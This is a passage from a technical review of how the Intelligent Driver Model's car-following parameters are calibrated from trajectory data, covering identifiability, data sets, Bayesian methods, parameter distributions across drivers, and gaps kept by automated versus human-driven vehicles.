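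*Identifiability of car-following dynamics* (Wang and Delle Monache, 2021) showed that all the IDM's parameters can be inferred from the gap alone, for almost any starting condition and almost any motion of the leader. This theoretical result ignores measurement noise and assumes a driver who obeys the equation exactly. In practice, whether the data can determine the parameters depends on the particular recording. For two simpler car-following models, the paper's numerical tests with a specific starting condition and leader trajectory found different parameter sets that the experiment could not tell apart.

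### The driving that each parameter needs

At speeds well below v0, the steady-state gap is about s0 + vT. A driver who follows at a constant 10 m/s with a gap of 17 m could have s0 = 2 m and T = 1.5 s, or s0 = 5 m and T = 1.2 s, because steady following at one speed determines only the sum. At a standstill vT is zero, so the gap is s0. Steady following at any other speed then gives T.

The desired speed v0 enters the equation only through (v/v0)⁴, which is tiny until the car gets fairly close to v0, so fitting it requires free driving. Fitting the maximum acceleration a requires data from a car pulling away with room in front of it. The comfortable deceleration b is the hardest to determine. It appears only in the closing-speed term, which vanishes when both cars have the same speed. Fitting b requires an approach to a slower or standing vehicle from some distance, and such approaches are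 rare and brief.

Treiber and Kesting sorted every instant of two of the Stuttgart recordings by driving phase. Following took up 72% of recording 1 and 65% of recording 3, while approaches took up only 2% and 3%, or roughly five and nine seconds respectively. The only approach from free traffic in recording 3 came in the first 20 seconds, and the driver braked at about 0.5 m/s². The fitted b of 0.65 m/s² is close to that, so it may reflect this one gentle manoeuvre rather than how the driver usually brakes.

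A short recording can be enough to estimate all five parameters if it contains every driving phase. Treiber and Kesting fitted 52 seconds of one car's driving on Lankershim Boulevard, a Los Angeles street with traffic lights. The car accelerated on an empty road, cruised, approached a standing vehicle, pulled away behind it, followed it, braked and stopped. All five parameters affected the fit. When they dropped the first 16 seconds, they could estimate only lower limits for v0 and a.

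Treiber and Kesting also found that adding more seconds of data can make the estimates worse. Shortly afterwards the same car sped up while its gap shrank, probably because the driver was preparing to change lanes, and a fit to that stretch would give a negative desired time gap T. *Calibrating the Local and Platoon Dynamics of Car-following Models* allowed T as low as −5 seconds for this reason and found negative values, which it interprets as failed lane changes. Treiber and Kesting recommend removing such stretches and using about 300 seconds of driving in total.

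### Why the desired speed ran to 70 m/s

In Stuttgart recordings 1 and 2, the fitted v0 stopped at the search limit of 70 m/s (250 km/h). Both recordings contain only congested and stopped traffic, so the drivers never came near the speed they would have chosen on an empty road.

In the steady-state formula, v0 has little effect on the gap in such traffic. For a car at 8 m/s with T = 1.2 s and s0 = 2 m, the gap is 11.92 m if v0 is 16.7 m/s (60 km/h), 11.62 m if it is 35 m/s and 11.60 m if it is 70 m/s. Doubling v0 from 35 to 70 m/s changes the gap by 1.5 cm, which is far too little to detect when the model's errors amount to metres. Kesting and Treiber found that the error hardly changed for v0 between 60 and 250 km/h. When Treiber and Kesting later removed the limits for recording 1, v0 rose to about 1,000 km/h and b to 6.9 m/s². Recording 3 includes a short stretch of free acceleration,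 and its fitted v0 was 58 km/h, the highest speed the driver reached.

Treiber and Kesting propose fixing such parameters at harmless values before fitting the others. If the data contain no free driving, they set v0 to twice the highest recorded speed. If the data contain no approaches, they set b to twice the hardest recorded braking. For recording 1 this gave T = 1.02 s, s0 = 2.26 m and a = 1.22 m/s², compared with 1.03 s, 2.25 m and 1.22 m/s² when all five parameters were fitted. An unrealistically high v0 therefore has little effect on T in slow traffic. In faster traffic, a higher v0 and a higher T can partly offset each other, because the first shortens the gap and the second lengthens it.

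Some researchers go further and fix v0, s0, a, b and δ, so that only T varies. *Direct Data-driven Predictive Control* (2026) does this to simulate human drivers in mixed traffic, and takes the distribution of T from fits to US trajectories. This avoids boundary solutions in the other parameters. But if two drivers differ in their minimum gap, fixing s0 will make part of that difference appear as a difference in T.

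### What the data sets contain

The most widely used recordings differ in length, sensor and road, and these determine which driving phases they contain.

| Data set | Followers | Length of one recording | Sensor | Road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stuttgart | Human | 250 to 400 s | Radar on the following car | City street |
| NGSIM, Interstate 80 | Human | The time taken to drive about 500 m | Fixed cameras | US freeway |
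| HighD | Human | Up to about 60 s | Drone | German motorways |
| Waymo Open Dataset | Driverless-type (Level 4) and human | 20 s | Lidar and cameras on the automated car | Mostly city streets |
| OpenACC | Adaptive cruise control | About 1,000 s | Satellite positioning | Public roads and test tracks |

When cameras record a fixed stretch of road, slower cars stay in view longer. Researchers who keep only long trajectories, because these are better for fitting, therefore end up with congested traffic and lose the evidence about the desired speed v0. HighD covers sections of 420 m, so a car that stays in view for 50 seconds averages at most 8.4 m/s, or 30 km/h. In the NGSIM recording of Interstate 80, which covers 15 minutes of an April afternoon in 2005, a 30-second trajectory implies an average speed of at most about 60 km/h. *Calibrating the Local and Platoon Dynamics of Car-following Models*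 required at least 30 seconds and no lane changes, which, with a few further filters, left 876 usable pairs out of 3,366 trajectories.

NGSIM is also noisy. Treiber and Kesting list negative speeds, negative gaps, implausible accelerations and vehicles that jump forwards, backwards or sideways, though other researchers have since cleaned the Interstate 80 data. Noise seems to distort the fitted parameters less than missing driving phases do, at least when the fit uses a full simulation. Treiber and Kesting generated data with the IDM, added errors like those of a human driver and fitted the model again. The errors did not significantly bias the estimates, although the estimates scattered more than the error margins calculated by the software.

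The Waymo data come from the automated car's own sensors, which also track the human drivers around it. Hu, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Autonomous Vehicle's Impact on Traffic*, watched the recordings and picked out 196 AV–HV pairs, 274 HV–AV pairs and 1,032 HV–HV pairs. Only 3.5% of the segments were on freeways. The recorded positions, speeds and accelerations were inconsistent with one another, so they removed outliers and smoothed the data. More seriously, every trajectory lacked some driving phases. The Lyft Level 5 data also come from on-board sensors, in this case on Level 4 test cars, and consist of short clips.

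In one OpenACC experiment, a human drives the first car of a platoon and four cars follow under adaptive cruise control for about 1,000 seconds. That is ample for fitting, but the cars are using driver assistance rather than a driverless system. TGSIM, the aerial US recordings that include the Interstate 294 data, has automated and human-driven vehicles on the same road, though the automated ones on Interstate 294 are at Level 1. Ultra-AV combines existing data sets in a common format, so the length and noise of each trajectory depend on its source. Researchers therefore have long recordings of driver assistance, but mostly short clips of driverless-type systems.

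### A test with known parameters

Hu and colleagues used simulated drivers to test whether 20 seconds of data is enough to determine the model's parameters, because the true parameters of real drivers are unknown.

They divided driving into four phases: accelerating behind a leader (A), following at constant speed (F), decelerating (D) and standing (S). They chose eight combinations of these phases that resemble the Waymo clips, and ten real leader trajectories for each combination. For every leader they generated ten sets of IDM parameters and simulated a follower with each set, starting from the real follower's speed and gap. This gave 100 trajectories per combination and 800 in all, each 20 seconds long with ten points a second. They then fitted the IDM to these trajectories as if the parameters were unknown, minimising the root mean square error of the gap. The search ranges were 10 to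 30 m/s for v0, 0.1 to 3 s for T, 0.1 to 10 m for s0, and 0.5 to 5 m/s² for both a and b.

| Phases in the clip | Parameters with an average error above 10% |
|---|---|
| F | Fit not trustworthy, though T came out reasonably well |
| AF | s0 |
| FD | None |
| DS | a |
| AFS | b |
| AFD | None |
| FDS | v0 |
| AFDS | v0 |

The fitted time gap T was accurate to within 10% on average in all seven combinations with more than one phase. Clips that included a standstill generally gave a more accurate minimum gap s0, as the equation suggests.

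Other results in the table do not fit the rule that each parameter needs its own phase. The test recovered b from clips with no deceleration phase (AF), and it failed to recover v0 only in two combinations that include a stop. One likely reason is that the simulated followers obeyed the IDM exactly and the data had no noise. In such data, a 1.5 cm difference in the gap is evidence about v0, but on the road it would be lost in measurement errors and the driver's own fluctuations. The test therefore gives a best case for 20-second clips. It is good evidence that T is the most robust parameter, but weak evidence that the others can be recovered from real clips.

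Hu and colleagues used the results of the simulated test to filter their Waymo fits. They excluded pairs that contained only steady following. They also discarded s0 from AF clips, a from DS clips and b from AFS clips, and removed every boundary value. They left v0 out of the comparison because speed limits may influence it. Because the filters follow the simulated test closely, they keep some values whose reliability the test may have overstated, such as b from AF clips.

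They checked s0 against the measured distance between stopped cars, which includes the length of a vehicle. Subtracting the average fitted s0 from this distance left 4.78, 4.49 and 4.6 m for the three pair types, close to the 4.5 m length of a typical car. This supports the average s0 but cannot confirm a or b.

Most fitted values at the boundary of the allowed range probably come from clips that contain no evidence about the parameter, but removing them also removes drivers whose true values lie outside the range. This matters most for the time gap T, because a safety study most needs to keep the drivers who follow extremely closely.

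### Variation within one driver

If a driver's habits change during a recording, even a complete recording yields only an average, as with the driver who left three different gaps at three red lights. *Calibrating the Local and Platoon Dynamics of Car-following Models* estimates the size of this effect by fitting the Interstate 80 data in two ways. With separate parameters for each follower, the variance of the gap error was 1.74 m², which the paper attributes to variation within drivers. With one set of parameters for a whole platoon, it was 12.01 m². The paper attributes the difference of 10.27 m² to variation between drivers, which is 5.9 times as large as the variation within drivers.

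The calculation counts the model's shortcomings as variation within drivers, so the true ratio may be even higher. The ratio was only 0.6 when the fit measured errors in speed instead of gap, because in congestion the leader largely determines the follower's speed, while the follower can choose the gap.

*A Strictly Proper Scoring-Rule Theory for Calibrating Stochastic Car-Following Models* (2026) uses repeated runs with the same driver and the same leader motion. It attributes 75.3% of the unexplained variance to differences between drivers and 24.7% to variation within individual drivers.

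*Automated-Truck Penetration Shapes Human Drivers' Car-Following Margins Near Motorway Ramps* (2026), a driving-simulator study, found contrary evidence for T itself. A driver's desired time gap varied more from one following episode to the next than between drivers, partly because it changed with speed. Drivers still differed considerably, with steady-state time gaps ranging from 1.0 s at the 10th percentile to 2.4 s at the 90th, and giving each driver a separate value improved predictions of new data. Some of the variation may come from people getting used to the simulator, according to the study.

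Part of the disagreement probably comes from comparing short episodes with long runs. The error in estimating T from one short episode looks like variation within the driver, whereas a long run averages much of that error away. Each Waymo clip is a short episode, so the spread in T among clips will overstate how much drivers differ, although hundreds of clips can still give a reliable average T for each pair type.

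Some driving habits may be steadier than the time gap T. *From Micro to Macro Flow Modeling* (2025) describes each vehicle in TGSIM with a measure based on jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, and reports that this measure stays roughly constant for each driver over time. *A Driving Regime-Embedded Deep Learning Framework for Modeling Intra-Driver Heterogeneity* (2025) instead lets behaviour depend on the driving phase. It builds phases such as accelerating and steady following into a neural network, but the network's parameters are harder to interpret than the IDM's.

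### Ranges of values and correlated errors

Bayesian calibration gives a range of plausible values for each parameter, with their probabilities, instead of a single best set. It starts from a prior, which is a distribution of the values considered plausible before seeing the data, and gives more weight to values that make the recorded driving more probable. The resulting distribution is called the posterior. The data determine a parameter if its posterior is narrow, and add no information about it if its posterior matches the prior.

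Zhang and Sun (2022), in *Bayesian Calibration of the Intelligent Driver Model*, fitted the model to 20 drivers from HighD, ten in cars and ten in trucks, each recorded for at least 50 seconds. They centred the prior on published IDM values, including v0 = 33.3 m/s and b = 1.67 m/s². Their hierarchical version gives each driver separate parameters drawn from a shared population distribution, which is estimated at the same time. The estimates for a driver with little data therefore also draw on data from the other drivers.

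Zhang and Sun's data could not determine v0. The traffic they selected was stop-and-go, with no free driving. For one car driver, the average fitted v0 was 29.6 m/s in the hierarchical version of the model and 15.6 m/s when they fitted the driver separately, using the same recording. They report that a weak prior left v0 undetermined and a strong one returned the value they had put in. The same driver's b stayed between 1.65 and 1.73 m/s² in four versions of the model, but the prior was centred on 1.67, so this stability may come from the prior and not from the driving.

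The posterior also shows how parameters compensate for each other. Zhang and Sun found a strong negative correlation between s0 and T, because a larger s0 can offset a smaller T in s0 + vT, and a strong positive correlation between a and b. Simulating a population by drawing each parameter independently will therefore create combinations that no driver in the data had.

The other change is to let the model's errors be correlated over time. Simple Bayesian versions of the IDM assume that the difference between the model's acceleration and the real one is independent at every instant. But if a driver is braking harder than the model predicts, the same will almost certainly be true a fifth of a second later. Treating the two errors as independent counts nearly the same evidence twice and biases the parameters. Zhang and Sun modelled the correlation and estimated that it fades within about five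 seconds. *Calibrating Car-Following Models via Bayesian Dynamic Regression* (Zhang, Wang and Sun, 2023) uses a more flexible description, in which each error depends on several earlier ones, a fifth of a second apart. The table gives the average fitted values for the HighD population.

| Treatment of errors | v0 (m/s) | s0 (m) | T (s) | a (m/s²) | b (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 21.1 | 3.72 | 0.95 | 0.52 | 1.54 |
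| Correlated (Zhang and Sun) | 16.9 | 3.54 | 1.18 | 0.55 | 2.15 |
| Depends on 1 earlier error | 29.7 | 3.22 | 1.19 | 0.77 | 4.13 |
| Depends on 3 earlier errors | 25.0 | 2.97 | 1.21 | 0.81 | 2.44 |
| Depends on 5 earlier errors | 27.1 | 2.84 | 1.24 | 0.81 | 3.42 |

Allowing for correlated errors raises the desired time gap T by 0.23 to 0.29 seconds, and the new value depends little on how the correlation is described. This increase is as large as many of the differences between groups of vehicles that researchers want to explain. The comfortable deceleration b varies between 2.15 and 4.13 m/s² depending on the description, so the data do not determine it.

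Local calibration of Stuttgart recording 3, which also assumes independent errors, gave a lower T than the full simulation. Treiber and Kesting trust the simulation more, mainly because it automatically reproduces the correlation over time. A T from a full simulation is therefore probably closer to the Bayesian values that assume correlated errors than to those that assume independent errors.

The improved error model also predicts the gap more accurately. In five-second simulations, the predicted gap was off by an average of 0.60 m with independent errors, 0.52 m with Zhang and Sun's version and 0.43 m when each error depended on five earlier ones. Zhang and colleagues also found that a driver who accelerates more than the model predicts tends to accelerate less than predicted five to ten seconds later.

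These methods are slow because they draw thousands of samples for each driver. Kong, Zhang and Sun (2026), in *Active Simulation-Based Inference for Scalable Car-Following Model Calibration*, instead trained a neural network on simulated trajectories with known parameters. Given 15 seconds of a new driver's trajectory, the network produces that driver's posterior in a single pass. In ten-second simulations on HighD, the average gap error was 2.46 m with correlated errors, compared with 3.38 m for Zhang and Sun's method. The comparison is somewhat uneven because Kong and colleagues gave the older method one set of parameters for all drivers, the only version that was practical to run on so much data. Much of the gain may come from treating drivers individually.

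Kong and colleagues state that several parameter sets can often explain the same trajectory, and a faster fitting method does not remove this ambiguity. They also note that HighD provides no true parameter values against which to check their estimates. How best to describe the errors is also unsettled. In the repeated runs that *A Strictly Proper Scoring-Rule Theory for Calibrating Stochastic Car-Following Models* analyses, errors five seconds apart had a correlation of 0.57. A version of the IDM whose desired time gap jumps at random produced a correlation of 0.15, while a version with persistent disturbances in acceleration produced 0.64.

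## Distributions of fitted parameters across drivers

Calibration gives one set of IDM values for each recorded driver, but a simulated road may need thousands of drivers. Giving them all the average values would leave out drivers who follow unusually closely or brake unusually late. Treating different vehicles as identical can also overestimate string instability, the growth of a speed disturbance as it passes back along a line of cars, according to earlier work cited in *Understanding traffic flow evolution in mixed autonomy traffic* (Lyu, Guo and Roncoli, 2026). Researchers therefore usually draw each simulated driver's parameters at random from a distribution. *Characterizing driver heterogeneity within stochastic traffic simulation* (2021) describes random variation around average values as the prevalent way to simulate different driving behaviours.

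### From a histogram to a curve

Estimating how a parameter is distributed across drivers requires fitting the IDM to many of them. Kesting and Treiber had too few Stuttgart trajectories for this and pointed to the NGSIM data as a source. With several hundred fits, a researcher can plot a histogram of one parameter's values and choose a family of curves, such as the normal curve. A program then finds the member of that family under which the fitted values are most probable. The two or three numbers that define this curve replace the hundreds of fitted values, and a simulation can sample from the curve to generate any number of new drivers.

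Any family of curves has a best-fitting member, even if none fits well, so the fit needs to be tested. *Modeling Headway in Heterogeneous and Mixed Traffic Flow* (Leungbootnak, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses two common tests. The chi-square test compares the number of values in each bin with the number the curve predicts. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares cumulative shares. If 30% of drivers have a T below 1 second and the curve predicts 24%, the distance at 1 second is 0.06, and the test statistic is the largest such distance at any value of T. With 500 drivers, a distance above about 0.06 would arise by chance less than 5% of the time if the curve were right. This threshold is too lenient when the curve was fitted to the same 500 values, because fitting has already moved the curve closer to them.

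*Calibrating the Local and Platoon Dynamics of Car-following Models* uses the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance to compare the distributions of fitted values obtained with different error measures. For the minimum gap s0, the relative and mixed errors gave distributions only 0.02 apart. For the comfortable deceleration b, fitting the gap and fitting the speed gave distributions 0.27 apart. With 876 pairs of vehicles, a distance of about 0.065 would be significant. The distribution of b therefore depends on the fitting method as well as on the drivers.

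### Fitted time gaps and observed headways

Some simulations skip calibration and take T from measured headways. *Augmented Driver Behavior Models for High-Fidelity Simulation Study of Crash Detection Algorithms* (2022) fits a gamma distribution to drivers' average headways in NGSIM data and draws each simulated driver's desired headway from it. The distribution has a shape of 9.15 and a second parameter of 0.31, which the paper calls a rate. A rate of 0.31 would make the average headway almost 30 seconds, so the parameter must be a scale, which gives an average of 2.84 seconds.

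That paper defines headway as the time gap, meaning the time the follower would need to reach the leader if the leader stood still. At a steady 10 m/s, with s0 = 2 m and v0 = 30 m/s, a time gap of 2.84 seconds corresponds to a T of 2.62 seconds. Using the observed time gap as T would make the simulated drivers more cautious than the real ones, so a test of crash detection would contain too few close calls.

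The spread of fitted T also differs from the spread of observed headways. Identical drivers have different headways when they drive at different speeds, and observed headways may include drivers who are too far from the vehicle ahead to be following it. Fitted values of T avoid both problems, but they contain fitting errors, which are large for short recordings, so neither spread measures only the differences between drivers.

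*Modeling car-following behavior on urban expressways in Shanghai* compares calibrated parameters with parameters read directly from recordings of the same drivers. The directly read parameters generally correlated with the calibrated ones and had similarly shaped distributions, but all except the desired speed were higher. Simulations that used the directly read values had significantly larger spacing errors. The distribution of observed headways therefore should not be used as the distribution of T.

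### Cars and trucks on Interstate 294

Bafandkar and Talebpour chose Interstate 294 for their fits because it had many trucks. Their fitness function mostly measures error in the gap. They fixed δ at 4 and set the desired speed to 120 km/h for cars and 80 km/h for trucks. For the minimum gap s0, they used the average for each pair type: 2.66 m for a car behind a car, 2.73 m for a car behind a truck, 2.74 m for a truck behind a car and 3.99 m for a truck behind a truck. They described the other three parameters with curves.

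For the maximum acceleration a they used a Weibull curve, which has a location m, a scale λ and a shape k:

f(a) = (k/λ) ((a − m)/λ)^(k−1) exp(−((a − m)/λ)^k), for a ≥ m.

The location m is the lowest possible value, the scale λ stretches the curve, and the shape k determines where its peak lies. The mean is m + λΓ(1 + 1/k), where Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions. For cars, m = 1.81, λ = 0.97 and k = 1.39 give a mean of 1.81 + 0.97 × 0.913 = 2.70 m/s². For trucks, m = 1.39, λ = 0.59 and k = 1.51 give a mean of 1.92 m/s².

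These values are high. All the Stuttgart fits of a were below 1.6 m/s², and Treiber's website lists 2.5 m/s² as the upper end of the realistic range. More than half of the cars drawn from the Illinois curve would exceed 2.5 m/s². Every diesel truck would also have a higher a than the electric trucks in the same simulation, for which Bafandkar and Talebpour set a to 1.3 m/s². Freeway traffic may contain few vehicles pulling away from a stop, in which case the recordings provide little information about a.

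For the comfortable deceleration b they used a Rayleigh curve, which has a single parameter, the scale σ:

f(b) = (b/σ²) exp(−b²/(2σ²)), for b ≥ 0.

The Rayleigh distribution is a Weibull distribution with shape 2 and scale σ√2. Its peak is at σ and its mean is σ√(π/2), or about 1.25σ. With σ = 1.33 m/s² for cars and 0.84 m/s² for trucks, the mean comfortable deceleration b is 1.67 and 1.05 m/s², respectively. The mean for cars equals the default value that Treiber and colleagues published in 2000. Because the distribution has only one parameter, its standard deviation is always 52% of its mean, however much the drivers vary. It also starts at zero, so about 7% of cars and 16% of trucks would have a b below 0.5 m/s², which means that they begin to brake very early for a slower vehicle.

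For the desired time gap T they used an exponentially modified normal curve. It describes the sum of a normally distributed value and an exponentially distributed one, which gives a bell with a long tail to the right. Bafandkar and Talebpour call it "Exponnorm", its name in the Python library SciPy. In SciPy's convention, a draw is

T = m + σ(Z + K·E),

where Z is a standard normal number and E an exponential one with a mean of 1. The mean is m + Kσ. For trucks, the location m is 1.90 s, the scale σ is 0.79 s and the shape K is 0.22, so the mean is 1.90 + 0.22 × 0.79 = 2.07 s. The exponential part is small and the curve is almost a plain bell. About one truck in 200 would draw a negative T, so a simulation has to reject such values.

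| Parameter | Curve | Mean, cars | Mean, trucks | Lowest possible value, cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a (m/s²) | Weibull | 2.70 | 1.92 | 1.81 |
| b (m/s²) | Rayleigh | 1.67 | 1.05 | 0 |
| T (s) | Exponentially modified normal | Depends on unprinted digits | 2.07 | About 0.50 |

Bafandkar and Talebpour plot the curves over the histograms but report no goodness-of-fit test.

### The fit of T for cars

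The fitted distribution of T for cars has a location of 0.50 s, a shape of 2341.40 and a scale of 0.00. The scale σ must be a positive number below 0.005 that was rounded to 0.00, because a scale of exactly zero would leave no variation between cars. The mean is 0.50 + 2341.40σ, which could be anywhere from 0.5 to about 12 s. A scale of 0.0003 gives a mean of 1.20 s, 0.0004 gives 1.44 s and 0.0005 gives 1.67 s, so a change of 0.0001 in the scale shifts the mean by almost a quarter of a second. A simulation using the printed values would give every car a T of 0.50 s.

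The shape of the curve is easier to determine. The normal part has a standard deviation of less than 0.005 seconds and effectively disappears. What remains is a plain exponential that starts at 0.50 seconds:

f(T) = (1/τ) exp(−(T − 0.50)/τ), for T ≥ 0.50,

with τ = 2341.40σ. An exponential is highest at its starting point, so the most likely driver in this population is the one with the shortest time gap, 0.5 seconds.

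The Illinois curve is a shifted exponential, which is an odd description of how people choose a following distance. Exponential curves suit the time between events that happen independently. According to Leungbootnak and colleagues, early researchers used them for headways on roads with so few vehicles that they could neglect the interactions between them. They also report that the shifted exponential often fails goodness-of-fit tests even for headways. Studies they review found that the log-normal fits better in free-flowing traffic and the log-logistic in congestion. Both of these curves rise to a peak before they fall.

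A more likely explanation is that 0.5 seconds was the lower limit of the search range. The best-fitting exponential always starts at the smallest value in the data, so the shortest T that the genetic algorithm returned was probably 0.50 seconds. Many fits lie close to this round number, as they would if the search had reached a limit. *Calibrating the Local and Platoon Dynamics of Car-following Models* allowed T down to −5 seconds on another US freeway, and some fitted values were negative. A 0.5-second cut-off is also familiar. Leungbootnak and colleagues assume that no headway is shorter, because 0.5 seconds is about the lower bound of human reaction time.

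This is an inference, because Bafandkar and Talebpour give their algorithm's population size, number of generations and mutation rate but not its search limits. Hickert and colleagues found that such omissions are common. They also traced the popular calibration algorithms through comparative studies and found that all but one paper used its own version of each, so a reader cannot look up the usual limits either. Repeating the search with a lower limit of 0.1 seconds would settle this. If many values then moved below 0.5 seconds, the original limit had stopped them.

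The curve was made for a study of charging lanes and traffic flow, where it may do little harm, but it would matter a great deal in a safety study. If the mean is 1.44 seconds, 19% of the simulated drivers have a T below 0.7 seconds, compared with 7% under a normal distribution with the same mean and a standard deviation of 0.5 seconds. At 25 m/s, a car with T = 0.5 s settles about 18 m behind its leader. A person who needed a second to react to the leader's braking would cover 25 m before braking, and would hit the leader if both cars braked equally hard.

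If the drivers with a fitted time gap of 0.5 seconds are artifacts of the search limit, the simulated human traffic is more dangerous than the real traffic. Replacing any of these drivers with automated vehicles would then seem to reduce risk, almost regardless of how the automated vehicles drive. But some drivers may really have wanted gaps shorter than 0.5 seconds, and the limit would make them look safer than they are.

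### Drivers who do not exist

Separate distributions for a, b and T do not show which values occur together, so a program that samples from them has to draw the three numbers independently.

Drawing each parameter independently might produce a driver with T = 0.5 s, a = 2.7 m/s² and b = 0.5 m/s². At 25 m/s, this driver's desired gap is 15 m if the leader has the same speed. If the leader is 5 m/s slower, the closing-speed term adds 54 m and the desired gap rises to 69 m. This driver would tailgate but brake for a slower car from far away, whereas real tailgaters are more likely to brake late and hard. With a mean T of 1.44 s, independent draws would combine a T below 0.7 s with a b below 0.5 m/s² in about 13 of every 1,000 cars.

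Correlations between fitted parameters have two causes. One is that drivers have consistent habits, so a cautious person may both leave a long gap and accelerate gently. The other is the fit itself, because s0 and T can offset each other. Of two drivers who both keep a gap of 17 m at 10 m/s, one may be fitted with s0 = 2 m and T = 1.5 s and the other with s0 = 5 m and T = 1.2 s. Drawing s0 and T independently from these values will also produce simulated drivers with s0 = 2 m and T = 1.2 s, or s0 = 5 m and T = 1.5 s. Their desired gaps at that speed are 14 m and 20 m, although both observed drivers kept 17 m. The strong correlations that Zhang and Sun found within a single driver's estimates come from the fit.

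Wang, Dong and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive Leading Cruise Control in Mixed Traffic Considering Human Behavioral Diversity*, used a genetic algorithm to fit the IDM to 923 car-following episodes from the Interstate 80 recordings. When they fitted all five parameters, the values of s0, a and b clustered at the edges of the search range, so they fixed these three and fitted only v0 and T. This raised the average error from 6.0% to 6.7% and cut the computing time per episode from 16.8 to 5.5 seconds. The correlation between v0 and T across drivers was 0.24, which they preserved by drawing both values from their joint distribution.

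The correlation of 0.24 between the desired speed v0 and the time gap T is weak, since one parameter accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the other. It may come entirely from fitting errors, which tend to rise together because a higher v0 and a higher T partly offset each other. Wang and colleagues also scored the fit by speed, which determines T poorly, and found that v0 was distributed much like the highest speed each driver reached in congested traffic.

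*IntersectionZoo* (2024), a set of simulated intersections for training driving algorithms, draws all five IDM parameters from a joint distribution for each vehicle type. Trucks and buses share a distribution because the data did not distinguish them. A simpler way to keep parameter combinations realistic is to draw a recorded driver for each simulated car and copy all of that driver's values.

Keeping the correlations does not always improve a simulation, however. In *A two-level probabilistic approach for validation of stochastic traffic simulations*, Punzo and Montanino (2020) calibrated the car-following and lane-changing behaviour of every vehicle in three Interstate 80 scenarios, then checked which ways of drawing parameters reproduced the observed traffic patterns. Normal distributions, the customary choice, could not reproduce the congestion. Correlated parameters led to overfitting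 in the scenarios with little congestion, where the simulation matched peculiarities of the calibration data instead of traffic in general. The most robust option was to draw each parameter independently from a uniform distribution, in which every value within a range is equally likely.

Their result concerns traffic patterns such as queues, where the oddities of individual drivers can average out. An impossible combination of T and b matters more in a near-crash, which involves two particular cars. A uniform distribution is also questionable for safety work because it makes extreme drivers as common as typical ones, so the results depend heavily on where the range ends.

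### Parameters for a given traffic state

Lyu, Guo and Roncoli's November 2026 paper replaces fixed curves with a neural network that generates parameters for a specified situation. They were concerned that studies often take human and automated parameters from different sources, so an apparent difference between the vehicles may partly come from the sources. The Illinois study, for example, fitted its human-driver parameters to data from Interstate 294, but its automated cars follow a different model with an assumed target time gap of 0.5 seconds.

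Lyu and colleagues cut driving recordings from Ultra-AV, HIGH-SIM (highway recordings) and Lyft Level 5 into four-second segments sampled ten times a second. This gave about 10.6 million segments: 3.52 million HV–HV, 2.70 million HV–AV, 2.42 million AV–HV and 2.01 million AV–AV. The segments overlap because they come from a sliding window, so there are far fewer separate drivers than segments. Their "AV" category includes both cars with driver assistance, from OpenACC, and driverless-type test cars, from Waymo and others.

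The method has two stages.

1. A neural network reads the first two seconds of a segment and proposes values for s0, T, a, b, v0 and δ. The IDM then simulates the next two seconds with these values. Training reduces the squared errors in speed and gap and penalises values outside set limits, which for T are 0.1 and 5 seconds.
2. A second network learns how the fitted values are distributed, given the pair type and four averages over the segment: speed, acceleration, relative speed and time headway. When a simulation specifies these, the network draws a matching set of six parameters.

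The second network draws all six values together, so it can preserve the correlations between them. It also takes speed as an input, so it does not have to give a car on a highway parameter values typical of city traffic. Lyu and colleagues then used the generated drivers to study headways and stability in mixed traffic.

The comparison with a genetic algorithm used the root mean square error of the simulated speed and gap. In the table, "generated" parameters were drawn by the second network rather than estimated from the segment by the first.

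| Method | Speed error after 0.5 s (m/s) | Average speed error (m/s) | Gap error after 0.5 s (m) | Gap error after 2 s (m) | Average gap error (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic algorithm | 0.192 | 0.359 | 1.264 | 1.474 | 1.352 |
| Neural network, fitted | 0.266 | 0.333 | 0.214 | 0.613 | 0.409 |
| Neural network, generated | 0.311 | 0.550 | 0.287 | 1.250 | 0.751 |

The fitted parameters gave an average gap error 70% lower than the genetic algorithm's but a speed error only 7% lower, and the genetic algorithm predicted speed better over the first half second. The advantage in gap error is probably smaller than it looks, because a speed error of 0.19 m/s can change the gap by only about 0.1 m in half a second. Most of the genetic algorithm's 1.26 m gap error must therefore have another cause, such as a simulation that did not start from the recorded gap.

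Generated parameters are less accurate than fitted ones because they describe a plausible driver rather than the recorded one. Accuracy fell most for human drivers behind automated vehicles, whose average gap error rose from 0.25 to 0.69 m. In a longer test, Lyu and colleagues drew 500 parameter sets for one trajectory of each pair type and simulated 38 seconds without refitting. The gap errors were between 1.7 and 2.5 m, but four trajectories are too few to support a general conclusion.

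For safety, the distribution of simulated headways matters more than the average error. The simulated speeds, gaps and relative speeds were distributed much like the observed ones. The larger discrepancies were mainly in the tails of the time headway distribution, which include the shortest headways. The method is therefore least accurate for the drivers closest to a crash. Because these drivers are rare, training on average error does little to reduce these errors.

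Four seconds of driving is also very little data for fitting six parameters. Hu and colleagues could not recover some of them even from 20 seconds of noise-free simulated driving. For human drivers behind automated vehicles, Lyu and colleagues report an average minimum gap of 0.39 m, with a lower limit of 0.1 m. People do not normally stop 40 cm behind another car, so this value probably reflects segments in which nobody stopped. Lyu and colleagues warn against reading the fitted values as isolated measurements of drivers' preferences, because the values also reflect the road.

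The comfortable deceleration b of human drivers following other human drivers has a distribution with two peaks. When Lyu and colleagues separated the values by data set, the lower peak came from HIGH-SIM, which covers highways, and the higher one from Lyft Level 5, which covers urban and suburban streets. Drivers adjust their speed smoothly on highways but change it often in cities. The average b of 1.65 m/s² is close to the textbook value, but it lies between the two peaks and isn't typical of either group.

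A Rayleigh curve has a single peak, so a goodness-of-fit test should reject it for these pooled values. A curve with two peaks would still be wrong for either road, because it would give some highway drivers the braking habits of city traffic. If the human-driven pairs in the pooled data come from a different mix of roads than the automated ones, part of the difference in b between vehicle types will come from the roads.

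## Following gaps of automated and human-driven vehicles

Studies differ on whether automated or human-driven vehicles keep longer gaps. Driverless cars on city streets leave more room than human drivers do. On US freeways, the steady gaps of automated and human-driven cars differ by only about 2 m at 20 m/s. In a large pooled data set, automated followers have longer headways than human drivers at 10 m/s and shorter ones at 20 and 30 m/s. The studies recorded different vehicles on different roads, and some combine driverless cars with cars using driver assistance, so each result is hard to interpret without knowing which vehicles and roads it covers.

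### Driverless cars on city streets

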